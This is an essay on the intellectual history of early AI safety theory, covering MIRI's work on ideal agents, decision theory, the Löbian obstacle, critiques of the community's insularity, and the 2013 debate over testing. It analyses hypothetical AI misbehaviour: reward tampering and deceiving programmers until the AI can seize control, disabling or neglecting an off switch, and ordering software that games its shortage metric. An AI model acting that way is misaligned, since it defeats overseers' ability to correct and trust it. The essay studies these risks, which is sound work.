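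The blog was about mistakes in human reasoning, and calling something a mistake requires a standard. Yudkowsky judged choices by expected utility. His January 2008 post *The Allais Paradox* adapts a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Readers first choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, then between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Many people take the certain money in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second.

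No utility function allows both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, they imply:

U($24,000) > 33/34 × U($27,000)

0.33 × U($27,000) > 0.34 × U($24,000)

Dividing the second line by 0.34 gives 33/34 × U($27,000) > U($24,000), which contradicts the first line. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play, so anyone whose preference switches between the pairs violates the independence axiom.

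Yudkowsky then turned the inconsistency into a money pump. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, five minutes later, the setting of a switch determines whether the player gets the certain $24,000 or the gamble on $27,000. Before noon the player is choosing between the second pair of options, and pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, the player is choosing between the first pair, and pays another penny to set it back.

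A few weeks earlier, in *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky had written about people who kept telling him they knew the one simple utility function to program into a superintelligence. He replied that human values are too complicated for any simple function to capture, but he did not question whether a superintelligence would have a utility function.

A regular reader therefore met the same mathematics both as a norm that people should follow but mostly don't, and as a forecast of how a superintelligence would reason, since a machine that reasoned better than any human would presumably make fewer of the mistakes that the blog described. On a blog about bias, it was natural to picture the ideal mind as a human one without the errors. The forecast, unlike the norm, assumes that whatever process produces the machine will remove those particular errors. Omohundro argued for that assumption, but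 many readers probably absorbed it without noticing that it needed an argument.

In a note to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the Singularity Institute's researchers explained that by an advanced AI's goals they meant those of a future design with a utility function over "states of affairs", not those of existing reinforcement learning agents, which only maximize expected reward. They wrote that these existing agents might seize control of their own reward signals, and might never become superintelligent because they have no model of themselves and so cannot protect or improve their hardware.

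### Problems that fit on a whiteboard

The places where these people published favoured problems that could be studied without private data. A writer who wanted respect on LessWrong did better with a clean argument than with a case study. Anyone with a free evening could post a proof or a thought experiment, and readers could check it from the text alone. Forum writers were unlikely to have a hospital's incident reports or a manufacturer's failure data, and readers could not have checked such records.

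Funding also favoured theoretical work. Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute got 60% of its funding from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists total a little over £4 million, enough for a few salaries a year but not for a laboratory. The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) depended on private gifts, including large ones from the investor Peter Thiel. Neither institute made a product, ran a factory or answered to a regulator. MIRI also had its own reasons for doing theoretical work, which the next section covers.

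Distance from universities, which critics often add to this list, explains less than it seems to. The Oxford institute was inside a university, and its staff did the same kind of work as the outsiders in California. Sandberg recalls strong pressure in the early years to write papers that other academics would recognize, and outside faculty sat on the panels that appointed some of the researchers. Academic philosophers reward careful argument about imaginary cases at least as much as members of a web forum do. Both institutes lacked contact with organizations that built and operated dangerous machines.

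System safety could also have been studied with pen and paper, since much hazard analysis is done at a desk. But the analyst starts from a description of a particular system, including its controls, its operators and the people who supervise them. Nobody could have written that description for a superintelligence in 2005, though an analyst could write down a utility function for one without knowing how it would be built or who would run it.

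According to *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research, the field began a partial shift towards a more practical and empirical approach around the time OpenAI was founded and the foundation Open Philanthropy became active in it. This timing fits the idea that a lack of money had helped to keep earlier work theoretical, although AI systems were also becoming much more interesting to experiment on. The dates also make it less likely that large donations explain the rise of the agent model. Open Philanthropy's two large grants to the Oxford institute, of £1.6 million and £13.3 million, came in 2017 and 2018, when the theory was already complete and famous.

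### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the best-known academic study of this community in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. They call the people concerned with AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of them worked.

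*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes Ahmed and colleagues' method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's habits. It reports that they found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the community influence, and that members relied heavily on trust and reputation. They also saw a risk of monoculture, in which everyone makes the same assumptions and nobody is in a position to notice.

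Ahmed explained the study's origin to Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She had long seen the group at events in Berkeley and considered it tightly clustered but not mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field, and she wanted to know how this would affect the group. Some computer science professors used his foundation's money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and saw it as just another grant. The study is therefore strongest on the 2020s. It shows how a community with money, career advisers and prizes sustains its ideas, which is a different question from how a much poorer community chose them twenty years before.

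The journalist Celia Ford brought the complaint to a wider audience in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025. Ford describes researchers who train, find funding, publish, live and fall in love within a few overlapping circles in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even researchers who work on alignment professionally have to win the trust of existing members. Ford cites the claim that AIs will be "rational agents" as an example of the unsubstantiated claims that LessWrong has endorsed. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has written that such claims lead some established academics to think the forum's members are too ignorant to know how little they know. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

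Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the comparison with engineers directly and much more rudely. Greenwood's example is drones. American officials regulated them slowly, with help from aviation safety experts who studied how a drone might hit an airliner or fall on someone's head. Greenwood asks the reader to imagine that the money had gone instead to recent graduates and drone bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke depends on such dogs being impossible, but whether superintelligence was also impossible was the question in dispute, and aviation experts had no special knowledge of it. Greenwood has a stronger case in asking why donors did not fund the people with experience of keeping machines safe.

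### Outsiders by choice or by exclusion

Defenders of the early theorists reply that nobody else would accept them. For most of this period AI was not advancing quickly, and most AI researchers thought worrying about superintelligence was premature or silly. Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". When *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism, according to the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

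Sandberg's account supports this defence. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear place in an existing discipline, and in 2005 the study of humanity's long-term future had none of these. When AI practitioners doubted that there was real science in AI safety, institute staff responded by attending and publishing at AI conferences, which suggests they were not trying to avoid scrutiny. Even so, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024.

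Like the early theorists, the critics thought mainstream venues were closed to them and built a friendlier one. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had been circulating without finding a venue. Earlier reviewers had objected that such work was too negative about the community. So the editors gathered the papers in one issue, and the contributors reviewed each other's work. Building a friendlier venue doesn't make either group wrong, but the study of an insular community also went through an unusually friendly review.

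Exclusion explains the early years better than the later ones. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. He did not list rejection among the reasons. By 2025, as Saphra told Ford, AI safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

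Readers who replied to Ford in the comments at Transformer thought Ford's account was out of date. One wrote that most graduates of MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, now publish at a main conference. Another doubted that a fair comparison would show universities to be less insular, but neither reader gave figures.

### How much the history explains

Some critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, trace the field back through Extropianism and related movements to a second wave of eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, relies on their account. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements, told Hendrix that without them almost nobody would now be discussing human-level AI. This account has some merit as a history of the companies, since DeepMind's founders knew the movements well. But it explains little about the agent model,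 because the calculation that a machine gains 0.08 of a unit of utility by disabling its switch doesn't depend on what the person who did it believed about human enhancement.

The worry is also older than the forums. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the dominance of the machine would come nearer as machines became more capable. Russell and Norvig's textbook and Hutter's AIXI both came from academic computer science, so the early theorists did not have to import their model from outside AI. The forums added a large audience that had already accepted expected utility as the right way to think.

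When outsiders cannot test an argument, its origin helps them decide how far to trust it, because they want to know who has tried to refute it. LessWrong's record of catching errors is mixed. People there repeated Omohundro's mistake about the completeness axiom for years, although the economist Robert Aumann had published a utility theory without that axiom in 1962. Thornley's rebuttal appeared only in 2023. A decision theorist refereeing Omohundro's paper might have caught the mistake immediately. But Thornley posted his rebuttal on LessWrong, where the people who most needed to read it could argue with him in the comments.

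Insularity probably affected which questions people asked more than whether they caught mistakes. Anyone who followed the mathematics could find a mistake in the argument about the off switch, and eventually someone did. But it takes experience of hospitals or control rooms to ask which nurse on the night shift has the authority to press the switch, and whether she would be blamed for pressing it needlessly. Few people on SL4 or LessWrong had any such experience.

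## Studying ideal agents before any machine exists

MIRI's researchers did theoretical work partly because they could afford it, but they also thought that theory had to come first. Their method, unbounded analysis, means working out how a program could solve a problem with unlimited time and memory, and only then asking how a real computer might do it. The argument for it runs like this:

1. No superintelligence exists, so nobody can inspect one or learn from its accidents.
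2. People will need good reasons to trust the first one before it acts in the world, because its mistakes could be irreversible.
3. Good reasons include an exact account of what a safe machine would do.
4. Anyone who cannot write a program for a task on an unlimited computer cannot write one for a real computer either.
5. For much of what a safe machine has to do, nobody can yet write even the unlimited program.

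Researchers should therefore start with programs that have unlimited computing power, which they can study without a machine to run them. In July 2015 MIRI published a defence of this approach by Nate Soares, its executive director. Soares looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier, for instance if the goal were very simple and computing power were unlimited.

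### From Poe to Deep Blue

The main example in the 2015 essay is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring exhibit that appeared to play chess by clockwork. Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but one of his reasons, that no mechanism could play chess, was wrong. He based it on the fact that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

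In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a machine could play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these endings to find which positions are winning for the machine. On the machine's turn, a position is winning if at least one move leads to another winning position. On the opponent's turn, every move must lead to one. The opponent's freedom to choose, which had misled Poe, only adds branches to this tree of moves.

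No computer can finish this search. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So he also described a practical version that searches a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for example by counting pieces. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still searched a tree of moves and scored positions. Shannon's successors needed 47 years and many new ideas to get there, but they at least knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

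Chess suits the argument unusually well because its rules define winning, so Shannon did not have to. Defining a safe outcome is a large part of the theorists' problem. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) concede that application has often come before theory, and argue only that some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The US Air Force had given up fly-fix-fly for much the same reason, but its engineers already had a missile design to analyse.

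### What AIXI made visible

Hutter's AIXI specified an ideal agent completely, roughly as Shannon's tree had done for chess, so anyone could work out from the formula how it would go wrong. Each of AIXI's hypotheses about the world is a program, and AIXI uses only the observations and rewards that the program predicts. If its reward came from a score box on the wall, and some plan ended with the box open and the score stuck at its maximum, AIXI would follow that plan because it had the highest predicted reward. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing such a machine for tampering would only give it a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it could take control.

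With AIXI, theorists who worried about machines with the wrong goal could point to the exact term in the equation that caused the problem. A sceptic could object that a description in words, such as Bostrom's paperclip example, was vague.

The obvious repair is to give the machine a goal about the world instead of its reward. MIRI's 2015 essay tests this on an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with diamond. Diamond is simple to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The program has to model the world, predict what each plan would do to it, and then count the diamond in each prediction. It could not do the counting with AIXI's hypotheses, because it cannot look inside them to find the diamond.

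Being able to look inside the hypotheses doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the goal mentions atoms and the machine then discovers protons and electrons, a program has to identify the atoms in the machine's new model of the world. Nobody at MIRI could write that program, no matter how powerful the computer.

This kind of theory also helped people who wanted to build general AI. According to the same essay, DeepMind's founders counted co-founder Shane Legg's thesis among four signs that the time had come to start. Legg had worked with Hutter on the theory behind AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that their research might make intelligent machines easier to design in general, but expected it to help more with safe ones.

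### Decision theory becomes a research topic

In the formula for expected utility, P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. Unlimited computing power does not settle what "if" means here. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A very good predictor studies an agent and then sets out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor then leaves, and the agent chooses. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own choice as evidence about what is in the closed box:

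Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. Agents who reason this way usually leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million.

Evidential reasoning fails in other problems. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a taste for chewing gum, and gum itself is harmless. An evidential agent may avoid gum because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene, even though avoiding it doesn't reduce the risk of illness. MIRI's researchers looked for one simple rule that would do better than causal reasoning in the box problem and better than evidential reasoning in medical cases like this one.

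Few people face a reliable predictor, but a program can easily interact with a copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein use two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. For example, two hospitals might run identical ordering software and share a supplier during a shortage. If both copies order normally, each hospital scores 2. If both hoard, each hospital scores 1. If only one hoards, its hospital scores 3 and the other scores 0.

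A copy that reasons causally holds the other's choice fixed and finds that hoarding always scores one point more, so both copies hoard and each hospital gets 1. But identical programs with identical inputs make identical choices, so one hospital can never score 3 while the other scores 0. Each hospital gets 2 if neither copy hoards, or 1 if both do.

To reason correctly, the software has to work out what would follow if its own program produced an output that it logically cannot produce. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of such impossible cases. It was also unclear what the software should do if the other hospital's software used a different programming language, or made the same choice only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein thought causal reasoning might be good enough to produce a superintelligence, which would then make systematically bad decisions even with the right goals.

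A safety engineer would cap both hospitals' orders during a shortage, but the theorists wanted a decision rule that would also work in situations where nobody had thought to set a cap.

### An agent that rewrites itself

If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, a less capable machine, rather than people, may design the first superintelligence, perhaps by rewriting its own code. That machine would need a way to check whether the new version is safe.

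It cannot simply check what the new version would do in every situation. If it could, it would already have all the new version's answers, and the new version would be no smarter. As *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* explains, the difficulty lies in trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, which one cannot predict in detail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest model, the agents run into what MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle:

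1. Agent A acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe.
2. A designs agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. A can prove that B will do only what T proves to be safe.
4. To approve B, A must also prove that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can already prove. A therefore cannot prove in general that T's safety proofs are right.

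A therefore cannot approve B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. It can approve an agent with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can verify a weaker one. But that agent must choose an even weaker successor, so the machine's reasoning gets weaker with each rewrite.

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein describe work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The axioms can establish this conditional, and Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists, so both programs cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because neither cooperates without a proof that the other will. This works even if the two programs are not identical, so two hospitals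 with different ordering software could use it.

The obstacle depended heavily on modelling agents as theorem provers. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many similar difficulties arose in early probabilistic logics. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. The paper sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximizers can approve successors like themselves.

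### Requirements before verification

In August 2014 MIRI explained its choice of research in the essay *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant a machine that could pursue its goals in a very wide range of situations. The essay divides early safety research into work on verification, which helps engineers confirm that a system matches its specification, and work on requirements, which helps them decide what the specification should be.

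The essay's verification projects include tools for seeing why AI methods work, hardware and software built from scratch for easy checking, and proof methods for programs that adapt. It also suggests larger libraries of verified code, and a branch of mathematics that might let engineers reuse such code in new settings without losing much confidence in it. Its requirements projects include guarantees that a self-modifying agent will keep its core decision-making intact, ways for a machine to learn what its users want, and mathematical standards for ideal inference, decisions and cooperation. They also include restricted outputs, tripwires and fail-safes, which are familiar from safety engineering. The essay warns that an agent that does not help to regulate itself may look for loopholes in these safeguards.

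MIRI mostly chose to work on requirements because it expected this to improve its understanding of the whole problem and found the relevant mathematics "much less crowded". Soares and Fallenstein likewise call program verification "absolutely crucial" but leave it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

MIRI knew of the engineers' work. Its essay quotes an Air Force paper on flight-critical systems and cites the computer scientist John Rushby on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. MIRI had only three people on its research team in July 2015, so it had good reason to avoid work that others were doing. But a field with many researchers may still neglect a particular problem. By 2016 Soares doubted that specialists in automated proof would develop the tools that advanced AI needed without encouragement, and MIRI was supporting work on such tools.

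Work on requirements could also have led MIRI to system safety, which looks for accidents that happen when every part meets its requirements but the requirements are wrong. But MIRI's requirements mostly concerned how an agent reasons. A system safety engineer would set requirements for the whole system the agent works in. In a hospital, for example, these would include who checks the shelves.

### Errors in programs nobody can run

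A programmer who misunderstands a problem usually finds out when the program crashes, but a program for a computer with unlimited computing power never runs, so its mistakes can last longer. When Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put part of the theory of self-trust into a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, they met difficulties that earlier theory had not revealed, according to MIRI's post *New paper*.

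Supporters of the method also warned that an idealized model can leave out what makes a problem hard. If a theorist assumes that an agent can simulate its successor perfectly, the problem of whether to trust the successor disappears, and the model gives no insight into it. Another mistake is to add a term for "all other effects" to a formula without explaining how to calculate it. Supporters saw it as a warning sign if a paper had been too easy to write. AIXI omits one such difficulty because it stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that appear once an agent is a physical part of its environment and has to reason about itself.

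Results about unlimited computing can also be misleading about limited machines. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 12 anonymous reviewers to assess three of MIRI's papers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes and answers them. One paper described a reasoner that would eventually get its probabilities right. A reviewer pointed out that, with limited computing, it might still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computing would later correct the mistake, while a less capable reasoner that admitted its uncertainty could be perfectly safe. This is a serious objection because a hospital, for example, has to act on the answer it has today. Soares agreed that the perfect can be the enemy of the good, but replied that he was trying to fill the most basic gaps in the theory of reasoning, not to achieve perfection.

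Other reviewers doubted that the Löbian obstacle would trouble practical AI, which would rely on rules of thumb. One suggested giving an agent enough extra axioms at the start to last through any fixed number of rewrites. Soares answered that this "helps in a sense" but misses the underlying problem, because MIRI never planned to run such agents. He also argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. But people more or less trust their own reasoning without ever having solved the obstacle, as Soares acknowledged. The obstacle alone therefore does not show that practical machines will fail.

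Yudkowsky defended the work on different grounds in an email that Soares reproduces. He wrote that the main benefit was conceptual clarity, which even a failed proposal could provide. His example was Armstrong's "utility indifference", which gives a machine the same utility for being switched off as for finishing its task. With the earlier figures for the off switch, leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 and disabling it is worth 0.98, so the machine leaves it alone. But if keeping the switch in repair lowers the machine's utility by 0.01, it will let the switch break, since being switched off is worth no more to it than finishing the task. Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original version "completely failed to work", but that people who knew of it would at least see that building an off switch was an unsolved problem.

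### Trained networks and the end of the programme

The method became hardest to apply when developers began to get useful behaviour from large neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. MIRI had not assumed that advanced AI would be a theorem prover, and in 2016 Soares wrote that it almost certainly would not be. But the programme did need designers who could apply the theory. Developers don't write a trained network's decision procedure, so they can't edit the code to replace it with a better one. Researchers could still use the theory to decide what to test for.

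Training also weakens the claim that if people can't solve a problem with an unlimited computer, they can't solve it with a real one. The claim holds for programs that people write and understand. But Soares and Fallenstein themselves noted that nobody can write out a rule for recognizing cats, while a machine can learn one from examples. They hoped that machines could learn human values similarly, but warned that a machine trained on pictures of happy people might infer that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build simple mechanical dolls.

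Developers can therefore get the behaviour they want without being able to explain why it will continue. Soares and Fallenstein thought that poorly understood systems might become superintelligent, and that people would probably be unable to align them if they did. Someone who accepts that prediction will see the success of trained networks as a reason for alarm rather than evidence against the theory. The reviewers who preferred to study practical learning systems were less convinced that safety required such a deep explanation.

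Soares had also hoped that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a largely unpublished attempt to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reports that this project had "largely failed", and Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. That verdict covered only the project that began in 2017, though critics sometimes apply it to the earlier work on ideal agents.

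MIRI gave up the earlier work more gradually. The 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update* made policy and public communication MIRI's main priorities, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, which had continued the study of ideal agents, would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, its own and others', "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

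These statements are about speed, and MIRI did not say it had been wrong to study ideal agents. But speed was part of the original case, because Soares and Fallenstein had expected their research to be useful whether superintelligence was ten years away or a hundred. Ten years later, MIRI's leaders no longer expected the research to be ready in time. One employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Demski continued the research on tiling after leaving MIRI. According to the *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he worked with four trainees in spring 2025, and their weekly meetings continued afterwards.

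## Why early theorists thought test results and failure rates would not carry over

Engineers gain confidence in a machine partly by testing it and counting how often it fails. MIRI preferred theory partly because its researchers thought such a record would be a poor guide to a superintelligence. They defended this view in October 2013 against three people who doubted MIRI's strategy.

### The conversation of October 2013

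Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting because he often agreed with two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, that MIRI was going about things badly. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei was a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, spoke for MIRI. The five, none of whom built aircraft, reactors or medical devices, met on 27 October, and MIRI (2014) published an edited and partly paraphrased 62-page transcript.

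Muehlhauser brought up engineering. He said that autopilot software has a different architecture from software written to solve a problem with as little effort as possible, because its designers need guarantees about its behaviour. Later he compared making a safe AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays upset the electronics. He thought a superintelligence would need all of this and much more.

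Yudkowsky thought the comparison might help people who had never considered what goes into a Mars probe. But he said the real task was harder, because a superintelligence would act in conditions nobody had tested and would change its own code. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because the rover's engineers could take advantage of a very restricted environment ("Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff"), and he doubted that their methods would work in more complicated settings.

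Steinhardt and Yudkowsky therefore both found the analogy too weak, but drew opposite lessons. Amodei asked whether designers facing so much complexity should try harder for formal guarantees or move away from them and think statistically. Steinhardt preferred statistics, while Yudkowsky wanted something closer to proof, though he added that formal logic is a bad fit for the outside world.

Muehlhauser treated the engineers' standards as a minimum, although critics later accused the early theorists of treating AI as wholly new. Near the end of the meeting, he suggested looking at what specialists in safety-critical systems normally require, because some people he talked to expected AI to need fewer guarantees than an autopilot. Steinhardt replied with a research problem he wanted MIRI to study, and nobody returned to Muehlhauser's suggestion.

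The two men spoke again on 21 January 2014, according to notes from MIRI (2014). Steinhardt advised MIRI to present AI safety as the problem of avoiding unacceptable software errors as people relied more on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people worried that it would lead researchers to work of little value. He guessed that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match a specification, might prove more useful than decision theory.

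### What engineers already knew about testing

Engineers who assess critical software also had reasons to distrust test results. The usual requirement for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This is not unreasonably strict, since a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Testing alone cannot show that software meets this requirement.

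Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Before testers could estimate a 50% chance of it lasting another billion hours, they would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

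Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten copies running at once, the average wait would be about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years.

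Fixing bugs as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

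In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the software that marks the results were correct. Both writers also complained that people credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on how much dependability anyone can demonstrate, when the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence engineers have about it.

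For an airliner, the other evidence comes from studying the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this evidence reduces the testing needed. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They can therefore test for 10,000 hours, put a few aircraft into service for a combined 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify the next year's flying.

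This method does not work for machine learning, because developers build such systems by experiment and cannot explain in detail how they work internally. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing is not enough on its own and that the understanding needed to supplement it is currently unattainable. Yudkowsky's insistence on understanding a system's inner workings was close to the standard engineering view. Steinhardt's confidence in statistics was further from it, though he also wanted more flexible ways to verify software.

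### A change of context

Yudkowsky trusted statistics when all the trials came from the same source. If 1,000 draws from a well-mixed barrel had all gone well, he said, he would trust the next draw to have less than one chance in 1,000 of going badly. But a real-world run that follows 10,000 simulated ones is not a draw from the same barrel. This is the problem of context change, in which a system acts under different conditions from those in which it was tested.

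Suppose the hospital's developers run their ordering software for 10,000 simulated weeks. In the simulation, the software can reduce recorded shortages only by keeping the wards supplied, and it does so every week. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in the next simulated week. That figure does not apply to a real week in which the software can also reduce recorded shortages by redesigning the form that nurses use to record them.

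Yudkowsky's example was an AI that aims to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and its programmers see 10,000 good results. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought the AI's model of the world was implausibly brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could distinguish happiness from a smiley face all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

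Engineers had run into the same problem with ordinary programs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test software in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. Software engineers have no general measure of how much "stress" an environment puts on a program, so they cannot add a safety margin the way a bridge designer can, by allowing for a heavier load than the bridge will carry.

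Steinhardt's main objection was that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with ordinary changes would break down long before it became superintelligent. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might first make mistakes that disabled them, so the machines that worked would tend to be the safe ones. Yudkowsky answered that although an AI has to work to be safe, it can work without being safe. An AI can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, but failed predictions will not reveal that its goal is wrong.

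Steinhardt accepted much of this. He agreed that a machine cannot learn what to value from information about the world alone, unless someone ties those values to something it can get feedback on. Amodei suggested having the machine explain its plans and people judge each step. The remaining disagreement was whether human feedback could correct goals as reliably as failed predictions correct beliefs. In the hospital, pharmacists could compare the shelves with the records every week. They would catch the trick with the form, as long as the software could not influence them too.

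### A system that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky thought any change a machine made to its own code could be a critical failure, because a damaged goal would guide all later changes. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of damaging the goal. After 1,000 rewrites, the goal has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of being intact. He therefore wanted the machine's core to approve changes by something like proof, so that the risk would not grow with every rewrite.

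Ordinary repairs pose a milder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault might do. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. A machine that rewrote itself every week would never run any version for more than 168 hours. Without other evidence, their formula gives a version that has run for a week without failing only an even chance of running for another week without failing.

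MIRI wanted proofs about only part of a machine. Muehlhauser's model was seL4, a small operating-system core that a team had formally verified as correct, although the drivers and other software around it were unverified. He imagined an AI with a verified core for making decisions and "whatever-the-hell-works" for vision and movement. Yudkowsky told Amodei that he would be happy to put a learned vision system from a company like Google inside a safe AI, as long as people understood its algorithm fairly well and it made no decisions about what to do. Engineers do something similar when they keep the critical parts of a system small and separate from the rest.

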